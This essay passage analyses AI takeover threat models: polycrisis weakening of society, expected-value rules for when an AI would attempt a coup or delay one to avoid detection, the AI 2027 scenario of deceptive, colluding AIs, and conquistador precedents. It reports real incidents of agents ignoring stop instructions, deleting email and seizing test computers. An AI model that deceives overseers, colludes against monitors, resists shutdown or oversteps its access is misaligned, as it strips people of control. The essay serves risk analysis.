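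The new equipment's record had given little warning of the failure. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that it had worked 68 times before, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. On 17 November the FAA still didn't know why the broadcast setting was on.

Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and pilots and controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 planes in the air. Medical, police and military flights continued, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. But people kept the system safe mainly by stopping most departures, which a country can manage without for an afternoon. Hospitals don't have that option, because they can't stop treating patients until their computers are fixed.

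The FAA was also able to switch off the new routers and rely on its 25-year-old ones while it investigated, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). But the flood of requests had overwhelmed those same old routers, and the FAA had planned to replace thousands of them. Replacing the contractor would be harder. Duffy said that it essentially owns and monitors the network, which leaves the government dependent on it. This is an ordinary example of Christiano's point that people can't easily withdraw work when nobody else is ready to do it.

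AI contributed indirectly to at least one outage. AI tools are finding many more security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers exploit them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. Microsoft's monthly release addressed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). If each fix independently had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious fault, that increase would raise the chance of at least one serious fault in a month from 6 percent to 71 percent.

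The Week cites experts who blame most of the outages on attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. The published causes don't support such a broad claim. The FAA's contractor was replacing old cables, and Microsoft has not said what its network fix was for. An Observer columnist who advises technology executives suspects that overwork contributed to some of the failures. The same staff have to install security fixes, finish older projects and introduce AI, often without clear priorities. Overwork is a plausible common factor, but the columnist has no inside knowledge of the incidents.

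None of these outages came close to a failure from which society couldn't recover. But they suggest that defending against attacks can itself cause breakdowns, and that more frequent repairs could exhaust the people who would have to respond to a larger outage.

### Whether people could still do the work by hand

People can take over from a failed AI only if they still have the skills. The best-known evidence that AI can erode these skills is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had started using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction, but in only 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months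 after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the result. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed when the AI was introduced. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original rate. AI should raise detection, so this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have regained their skill with practice.

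A newer experiment provides better evidence of causation, but it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not finish the work significantly faster. People who asked the AI to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. A single short task can't show how well someone would learn over several years.

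The design of the AI also matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Those who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Employers could also require staff to work without AI on some days, as airlines require pilots to practise emergencies in simulators.

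People are therefore probably becoming less able to take over manually in work where AI does the task and they rarely practise without it. Fewer beginners are also entering some of the occupations most exposed to AI, which could reduce the number of people who ever learn the work. The evidence doesn't cover power grids, water supplies or food distribution, where a loss of skill would matter most in Christiano's scenario. Air traffic controllers coped in November partly because they still direct planes every day.

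Even well-preserved skills are of limited use if too few people have them. A hospital that has replaced four fifths of its clerks with AI may still have some who can keep paper records, but too few to do so for every patient if the computers failed.

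## An AI takeover of an already weakened society

Bales argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that a society may be easier to conquer, as well as easier to break, once it has lost the staff and skills to manage without AI. An AI that could not take over today's society might succeed in one where AI had already caused several crises at once.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales's polycrisis model closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but it can also end in a deliberate takeover. Bales doesn't claim that this is the most likely future. He compares his method to that of NASA engineers, who study plausible ways for a mission to fail without first proving that any of them will happen.

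The model makes three assumptions about the coming decades. First, power stays divided among many governments, companies and other human institutions, so none of them can defy all the rest. Second, AI speeds up social change, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools. Third, no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, such as conquering the world to make more paperclips. These assumptions exclude an early takeover by a superintelligence, but they describe only how the period begins. The crisis may later make them false, for example by concentrating power in a few hands.

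The argument continues with three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI causes several distinct kinds of damage. Malicious people use it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and new weapons, and it also causes accidents, unemployment and inequality without anyone intending harm. Accidents could get worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because one mistake might bring down a whole connected system.

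The second claim, INTERACTION, is that these harms do much more damage together than separately. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would do 10 units of harm in normal times, and a wave of disinformation would also do 10. If the disinformation leads patients to ignore emergency instructions, the same attack might do 30, making the total 40 instead of 20.

Bales expects such interactions mainly because some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to all the others. He describes four ways this could happen.

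Unemployment and inequality can undermine the social contract. Drawing on the work of Peter Turchin, and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales describes a society in which rising inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a public that feels left out. The resulting unrest leaves the state less able to carry out its other functions.

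Dealing with AI's harms can also exhaust society. At its peaks, COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity for other patients. A long series of disasters can cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and fail to use the resources they still have.

The elite have the most power to solve a society's problems but may not act, because their money protects them and they may be the last to feel the effects. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less to someone who lives in a gated community.

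Finally, disinformation and rapid change can make it hard for people to know what is happening, and they are unlikely to agree on a solution if they can't agree on the problem.

The third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. A few people might gain lasting power over everyone else, or control might pass to AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow interests. Either could happen without an attack. The remaining route to catastrophe is an AI takeover.

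Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, so the paper doesn't assess whether AI's harms would outweigh its benefits. It explains how the erosion premise of the weakened-society argument could be true but doesn't show that the premise is true.

### Why the AI could be weaker and less ambitious

In the usual takeover scenario, an AI must be extremely capable to win and extremely power-seeking to risk trying. Many people doubt that developers will build such a system. Bales argues that these doubts are less plausible if society is already in crisis.

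If a few people or companies hold most of the power, the AI systems that work for them already have a great deal of it. If society has handed most of its decisions to AI, a group of systems acting together might need to do very little to seize control. People would also be worse at stopping them, because a divided and exhausted society is less likely to recognise the danger, agree to act, and carry out a joint plan.

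An AI would need less ability to take over a weakened society, so it would also need less ambition to try. An AI with only a mild interest in power might never attempt a very risky coup, but it might attempt a fairly safe one.

Bales's argument matters to people who think some AI systems might want power but expect society to be strong enough to deter or defeat them. Bales doesn't offer it as an independent argument that AI will take over. It gives no reason to expect that AI systems will want power, so it should not persuade anyone who is confident that they won't.

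### How weakness affects the decision to attack

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and the status quo at 50. Under the rule Sotala borrowed from Shulman, it attacks only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. Its chance against a healthy society is 20 percent, so it does not attack. If a polycrisis then raises that chance to 70 percent, it attacks, even though it is no more capable or ambitious than before.

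With the same numbers, a less power-seeking AI might attack the weakened society. One measure of how strongly an AI seeks power is how little it values the status quo compared with a takeover. An AI would attack the healthy society only if it valued the status quo below 20, but it would attack the weakened one at any value below 70. Many more possible AI systems are therefore dangerous to the weakened society.

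A society's weakness may also make failure less bad for the AI. If people are too disorganised to find and delete every copy of an AI after a failed takeover, the AI might value failure at 20 instead of 0. The chance of success it needs for an attempt to be worthwhile then falls from 50 percent to (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 37.5 percent.

But a society's weakness can also remove an AI's motive to attack, because the AI may already have most of what it would gain from a takeover. Suppose people have given the AI control of factories, budgets and laboratories, so that it values the status quo at 80. Its chance of success is still 70 percent, but it now needs a chance above 80 percent, so it doesn't attack.

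A society that has lost its resilience is therefore easier for an AI to take over, even if it has kept control of its AI. Handing over control also makes a takeover easier, but it gives the AI less reason to attempt one, because the AI already has some of what it would gain. People in a society that has handed over control may still be permanently disempowered without an attack.

The AI might not always prefer the status quo. If people tried to take back the factories and laboratories, the status quo's value to the AI might fall from 80 to 40, and a 70 percent chance of success would again be enough to make a takeover worth attempting. An attempt to recover control could therefore be the most dangerous moment, especially if people announced it long before they could carry it out.

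### A slow handover and a fast end in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a future in which people hand control to AI over about two years and then die suddenly. The scenario has two endings, and the takeover happens in the one called "race". Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare the scenario.

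By October 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research. Its safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but no proof. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

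Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by the end of 2027, but it decides not to because people could probably still switch it off. It makes itself useful and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of controlling their future, but they are unusually optimistic because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

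In 2028 officials still have to approve important decisions, but they almost always accept Agent-5's advice. Many people lose their jobs but are content because the government compensates them generously. America and China each let AI run new industrial zones to build weapons, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1. The treaty is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. By then everyone knows that the machines could overpower humanity, but each peaceful week makes people trust them more. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its expansion and kills them.

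An AI has reason to delay a coup if the improvement in its chance of success outweighs the risk of discovery. Suppose a coup would have a 70 percent chance of success in 2027 and a 95 percent chance two years later. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that people will discover the plan and stop it, waiting gives the AI an overall chance of about 86 percent (0.95² × 0.95). If the yearly chance of discovery is 20 percent, waiting gives it only 61 percent, and it would do better to act at once. Good monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attempt, but one that is less likely to succeed.

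Society in this scenario is weakened by a loss of control, though in most other respects it has never been stronger, with most diseases cured and poverty ended. People in Bales's crisis-ridden society would know that something was wrong, but people in this one might not.

The scenario is weaker evidence that a small push would be enough. A coup that was risky in 2027 is almost certain to succeed in 2030, but the AI has also become vastly more capable by then, so the story can't show how much of the AI's advantage comes from human weakness. It does suggest that the political part of the handover needs no extraordinary ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

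They have since revised the dates more than once. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A new model in December 2025 gave May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The dates were later partly because of limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

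The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence. The group updated once more after METR's report on Anthropic in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the latest forecast goes a little too far. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

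In November 2026, however, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the *AI 2027* scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the scenario had predicted. Real work is messier than the tests many forecasts rely on. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

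These revisions change when the events might happen, but not their order. A later date would give people more time to prepare, but also to hand over control to AI.

### Decisive advantage in a slow takeoff

In a 2019 forum post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain such an advantage even if AI progress is gradual. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. The opposing argument is that when many companies share in gradual progress, each leader has rivals that are only slightly weaker and can unite against it, so no one AI can dominate.

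As in an intelligence explosion, a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. An army with the technology of 1900 would have had a large advantage over one with the technology of 1870. If technology advanced 10 times as fast, a project would need only a three-year lead to have the same advantage. At 100 times the speed, it would need less than four months. An ordinary commercial lead could therefore become a military one as the whole field speeds up, without anyone making a sudden breakthrough.

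The conclusion depends heavily on the speed of industrial progress. A six-month lead would equal 5 years of industrial progress in the slower case and 50 years in the faster one. Rivals can also shorten a lead by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its research or buying its products. A four-month lead gives a project little advantage if its discoveries leak within three months.

Whoever controlled the leading AI would have the advantage. That might be its developer or, if the AI was misaligned, the AI itself. A smaller lead is also decisive in a weakened society, because the leader has less to overcome. Kokotajlo's argument and Bales's therefore support each other, although Kokotajlo's doesn't require society to be weak.

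### Failure through chaos and incompetence

In *AI 2027*, people lose to an opponent that plans years ahead. Other writers think much less might be enough to defeat them, because governments and companies could handle the transition badly. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how he thinks things would typically go wrong, though he also thinks they may go very well.

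In his scenario, AI takes between six months and three years to go from transforming the economy to superintelligence. At least three developers are within six months of one another. They can align their current systems well enough to make them extremely valuable, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence. The systems regularly deceive their users and try to switch off their own safeguards. Developers tolerate this because the systems are so good at coding, and no single incident is bad enough to make them stop.

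Five dangers then become serious at about the same time: a war between countries, misuse by a malicious group, a company that becomes too powerful for any government to control, a country that becomes too powerful for the others, and an AI that escapes human control. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the tension of the Cold War and the confusion at the start of the First World War combined. Everyone acts plausibly given the pressure on them and can blame somebody else.

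A calculation with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose a government that can concentrate on one danger at a time keeps the chance of each disaster to 4 percent. If the five dangers come one after another, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. If all five come together and the divided attention raises each chance to 10 percent, the total is about 41 percent. Eliminating one of the five would only reduce it to 34 percent. This is why Hobbhahn can't point to one problem that people should solve first, and why he finds the scenario unsatisfying.

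Hobbhahn portrays decision-makers as unprepared but not foolish, which Ihor Kendiukhov thinks is too generous. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, published in March 2026, he argues that most takeover stories are about whether a very intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation, and that they should also cover whether a moderately intelligent AI could defeat an incompetent one.

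His evidence is a list of blunders at AI companies. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the training signal, so the model learned to produce the sexual content it should have avoided. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email. It was deleting messages and ignored her instructions to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

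Kendiukhov extrapolates from such cases. A minister might order a company to switch off its safety filters because they hurt exports. Developers might reject an alignment method because it raises costs by 2 percent. People might openly help a misaligned AI because they find it exciting or profitable, so the AI would not need to trick anyone. This AI would be only slightly better than people at the relevant work, and a competent civilisation would catch it.

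Turchin and Denkenberger had already identified a similar stage in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. Their term is "young AI", meaning a system that is more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent, and that still has to fight for its own survival. They expect AI risk to be highest between the first self-improving system and the moment AI gains global power.

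Several replies to Kendiukhov's post question how bad the result would be. One commenter thinks an AI well short of superintelligence is much less likely to kill everyone, and that the disaster might instead destroy the conditions AI needs. If the internet filled with scams and faulty code, and chip designs became unreliable, people might return to paper and stop developing AI because it no longer worked. The loss would be severe but recoverable. Another commenter notes that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent either, so the two kinds of story differ only in degree.

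The blunders are real, but people noticed them and stopped most of the damage. They show carelessness, but not that people would fail to contain a dangerous system once they had recognised it. Kendiukhov's argument is also hard to use as support for the claim that AI weakens society. If civilisation is already this incompetent, a moderately capable AI could defeat it without weakening it first, and the argument would show that the threshold for a takeover is low, but not that it is falling.

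Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is closer to Hobbhahn's view. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects the transition to go well. If it doesn't, he thinks the most likely cause is a "hot mess", in which many moderate problems combine.

His example begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. This opposition slows the construction of data centres, and companies reserve their scarce computing power for the customers who pay most, which increases inequality. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to national security and the AI companies' own research. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one country believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

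In this story, a frightened government sets off the final disaster, without anyone having to intend it or any AI having to want anything. Public resistance is also less reassuring here than in Jedlička's account. Voters who block data centres may be exercising real control over AI and still contribute to shortages that push it into secret military projects. The votes of November 2026 came four months after the essay, but the local bans have so far delayed too little construction to cause such a shortage.

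### What could protect a weakened society

AI can also repair some of the weaknesses it exploits. Barak thinks it will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies now leave faults in their software partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features earn more money. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can fix the faults and still build new features. A small hospital that can't afford security staff could use AI agents to install updates and watch its network day and night. Barak is less sure about biological weapons, where defence depends on physical measures such as early detection, vaccines, protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

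Bales accepts that AI in government could make the state more capable, but he sets this aside to study the bad cases. Using AI this way would make society more resilient, but it would also give AI systems more access. For example, AI agents that protect a hospital's network also have access to it. Whether such agents make a takeover harder depends on whether they would act together against people.

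Barak considers this unlikely for systems like today's, whose faults he describes as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or ignore an obvious restriction to finish it, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. One AI can therefore monitor another. If each monitor independently catches half of all serious failures, three will catch 87.5 percent. Adding monitors doesn't help if they secretly side with the system they watch, as they do in *AI 2027*.

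Barak finds that scenario more realistic than the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but he thinks it has become less likely and that people would see warning signs. He can't rule out that more capable models will scheme. The OpenAI agents that took over the computers running their own test fit his description, since they were trying to do well on it. But their behavior also shows that a bounded fault can lead an AI to seize control of equipment.

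Early harm might also persuade people to act before society becomes too weak. Bales notes that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other dangers as well. One person replying to Kendiukhov hopes that a near miss would make organisations more careful. Bales doubts that such lessons would be enough, because the same crises reduce people's ability to act on them. Barak compares the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change. People might likewise respond quickly to a sudden AI disaster but slowly to a gradual loss of resilience.

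*AI 2027* treats this as an open question. After a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes public outrage, the government creates an oversight committee. In one ending, the committee votes to continue using Agent-4, by a majority that two members could have reversed by changing their votes. In the other ending, which starts from the same meeting, the company slows down and people stay in control.

Rival AI systems might also block one another. In the decision example, the AI has a 70 percent chance of defeating the weakened society. If a rival has a 40 percent chance of stopping an otherwise successful attempt, the AI's chance of success falls to 42 percent, and it does not attempt a takeover. But the two could join forces. Suppose each values the status quo at 50 and a shared victory at 60, and that together they have a 95 percent chance of success. The attempt is then worth 57 to each, so both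 would take part.

The American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* make such a bargain, although their goals differ. They design a joint successor that will respect the agreement, and each side replaces its old systems with it while the other side checks. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own machines as well as all of its rival's. The bargain works only if the AIs can reliably build a successor that keeps the agreement. A balance of power between AI systems would protect people better as long as the systems could not trust one another.

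The number of rival AIs might matter too. A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, begins with a four-way race. Four AIs would probably find it harder than two would to reach a secret agreement, and any of them might gain by warning people about the others. But a society in the middle of a polycrisis might be unable to act on such a warning.

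## The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires

No AI has attacked a weakened society, so writers on AI takeover often look to history for evidence. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo uses the best-known example, the Spanish conquest of the two largest empires in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Each empire had millions of people and lost its capital within two and a half years of the Spaniards' arrival. Both were deeply divided, and smallpox had reached at least one of them, so the conquests are a rough test of Bales's claim that a weakened society takes less force to defeat.

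### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés marched on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, gathering allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. The city stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards in. Cortés took him hostage and governed through him for several months.

In the spring of 1520, Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's and orders to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated him in a surprise attack and took over the surviving troops. Meanwhile, the men Cortés had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled. When the Spaniards and their allies fought their way out on the night of 30 June, the city's people, the Mexica, nearly annihilated them, according to McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995).

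Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox. It reached the coast in April or May and the capital in September or October, after the Spaniards had fled. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven them out, after a reign of 80 days. New Mexica rulers usually raided subject towns to establish their authority, but his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to. Cortés won the towns over one by one, often through diplomacy. Smallpox killed his allies' leaders too, and by his own account their people asked him to appoint replacements. McCaa quotes a military history that calls Cortés's victory "more political than military".

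For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city.

Historians still disagree about how many people smallpox killed. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the deaths in Mexico in 1519 and 1520 at 5 to 8 million, which would be a fifth to a third of a population of 25 million. Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026) gives only 3 to 4 million for all of the Americas. McCaa rejects both the claim that half the population died and the claim that the epidemic was as mild as those in Europe, but doesn't try to settle the number.

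McCaa thinks a lack of care made the disease deadlier. Most Spaniards caught smallpox in childhood, so healthy adults could nurse the sick. In Mexico adults and children fell ill together, and some people starved because nobody could look after them. Later outbreaks killed fewer people, partly because survivors of the first were immune and could care for the sick. The danger from smallpox therefore depended on how well the community could function, as we would expect if the weakened-society argument is right.

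### Pizarro in Peru

The Inca empire had about 10 million people in 1532, according to *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*. That is roughly 60,000 for each of Pizarro's soldiers. The emperor Huayna Capac had died of disease in about 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Their deaths led to a civil war, and some provinces the Inca had conquered rebelled, according to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*.

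Another son, Atahualpa, had just won the war when Pizarro arrived, claiming to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed him at a meeting, killed his retinue and took him hostage. For months the Inca obeyed their captive emperor, which kept the Spaniards alive. Pizarro executed him in 1533 and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of factions that had opposed Atahualpa.

According to many accounts, smallpox killed Huayna Capac, which would make the civil war a consequence of the epidemic. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". In 2026 researchers reported the first DNA evidence of the virus in Inca lands, from two bodies in northern Chile. The virus belonged to a lineage that had split from a European strain. But the bodies date from between 1492 and 1631, so they don't show whether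 smallpox arrived before Pizarro. The civil war clearly weakened the empire, whatever its cause.

### The conquests as precedents for AI takeover

Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in a campaign planned in 1506 and completed by 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons.

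Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better, it knows little about the place, and its members are fighting among themselves. He doubts that technology was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it, and suggests that the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. He later read a long history of the conquests and checked it against his expectations in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Inca knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

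In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI takeover might begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group could win and then find that its advisers were in charge. Similarly, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the native allies who had fought alongside Cortés.

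The January 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from AI, uses the conquests to illustrate power asymmetry. It argues that a more capable group doesn't need most of a society's resources if it can capture "a few critical levers of power". Pizarro gained the use of the Inca empire's chain of command by capturing Atahualpa, its ruler. An AI that controlled the systems a government uses to issue orders might gain a similar advantage.

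Another of the essay's examples comes closer to an AI taking over a weakened society, because the collapse came first and was the reason the outsiders were invited in. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing and the Ming emperor killed himself. A Ming general then let a Manchu army through the Great Wall to help defeat the rebels, and the Manchus went on to rule China. The essay suggests that an AI system brought in to manage an emergency could also become impossible to remove.

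### Whether the empires had to be weak first

Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what a small advantage in technology or strategy can achieve. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped this limit after reading three history books.

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about how much strength a society loses when its people die. Kokotajlo reasoned that even if disease removed 90 percent of an empire's strength, a force that had seemed to defeat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have defeated one 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 percent of its people can barely organise itself, so its strength falls by much more than 90 percent. But the first Mexican epidemic probably killed a third of the population at most, which would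 have made little difference to such a lopsided contest if strength depended only on numbers. Smallpox must therefore have helped Cortés mainly by killing leaders and disrupting alliances.

The two battles for Tenochtitlan come close to a direct test of the argument that a small push can defeat a weakened society. In June 1520 Cortés had more than 1,000 Spaniards, including Narváez's men, and the Mexica nearly destroyed them. Eleven months later, after the epidemic, he returned with about the same number of Spaniards and won. This seems to support the argument, but the epidemic can't fully explain his victory, because he had also gained tens of thousands of allies and built 13 boats to fight on the lake.

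After reading William Prescott's history of the conquest, published in the 1840s, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox above 10 percent and possibly above 50. Cortés had already ruled through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived, and the rebellion might not have happened without the massacre. One commenter warned that Prescott's history was a poor guide because historians now have much better evidence.

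The historian Matthew Restall gives more weight to a combination of causes. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, the first two of his five factors are epidemic disease and disunity among native peoples. Spanish steel also mattered. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives, because the Spaniards had far more native allies than soldiers of their own.

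Albuquerque's victories suggest that a small force can succeed without an epidemic or a civil war, though he took ports and did not try to conquer whole empires. But he still relied on local conflicts to find allies. All three commanders therefore needed opponents who were divided, though not necessarily in crisis.

This weakens the precedents as support for the claim that society must first deteriorate. Many of the Aztecs' subjects had resented them long before Cortés landed, and rival states divide today's world too. If ordinary division is enough, the threshold for a takeover may already be low. The Inca civil war is better evidence that the threshold can fall, because a few years earlier Pizarro would have faced an undisputed emperor and found no defeated faction to recruit.

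### Expeditions that failed

Famous conquests are a biased sample, since people tell fewer stories about failed expeditions. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán, where Maya warriors killed roughly half of them in a single battle. In 1528, Narváez led an expedition to Florida, where about 300 men marched inland and only four survived.

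When someone asked Kokotajlo about failed expeditions, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He doesn't think these failures undermine his argument, because the Americas had no other empires as large as the two that fell. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that he cherry-picked his cases, but it doesn't show that Cortés and Pizarro had good odds. If 20 expeditions each had an independent 10 percent chance of conquering an empire, the chance of at least two successes would be 61 percent, even though each commander would probably fail. Low individual odds are less reassuring with AI, because a single permanent takeover would be enough. If 20 AI systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of taking over, the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent.

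The Maya also held out much longer than the empires did, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697. A critic of Kokotajlo's argument attributes this to their political fragmentation. Rivalries between peoples gave the Spaniards allies, but the Maya had no single emperor whom the Spaniards could capture to gain control of the whole population. A society that ran its army, banks and food supply through one AI system would be more like the Inca empire in this respect.

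*Precedents for the Unprecedented* has the same selection problem. A commenter pointed out that it omits the many cases in which societies and living bodies successfully defend themselves, and the author agreed that including them would have made the paper stronger.

### Conquest without extinction

The conquests are good evidence that a large society can lose its sovereignty to a small group of outsiders, but the loss took longer than the usual story suggests. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with "stunning rapidity". In Peru the Spaniards installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he rebelled and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements. He failed to retake Cuzco, but the Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro's arrival. In Mexico the Spaniards at first governed largely through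 local elites and existing systems of tribute.

A critic told Kokotajlo that, for these reasons, the Spaniards hadn't conquered the empires in the way people now imagine. Kokotajlo answered that a people loses its sovereignty when the "window of opportunity" for resistance closes and it no longer has a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if they need another century to control every village. This is close to the idea of permanent disempowerment and has the same practical difficulty. Manco's rebellion suggests that the window in Peru was still open years after Atahualpa's death, but nobody at the time could have known when it would close.

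Many of the deaths came after the conquest. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people in the Mexican highlands. They think the cause was a local haemorrhagic fever made worse by extreme drought, so an independent Mexico might have suffered badly too. The archaeologist Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show Peru's population fell by about half in about 30 years. Forced labour, hunger and Spanish violence contributed to that decline, which suggests that losing political power can expose people to further harm long after the fighting ends.

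Even so, the peoples of both empires survived, and millions of their descendants still speak Nahuatl and Quechua. Bunk's *The Empire of All Maladies* cites the Indigenous archaeologist Michael Wilcox, who criticises histories that dwell on Indigenous disappearance and overlook the people who are still there.

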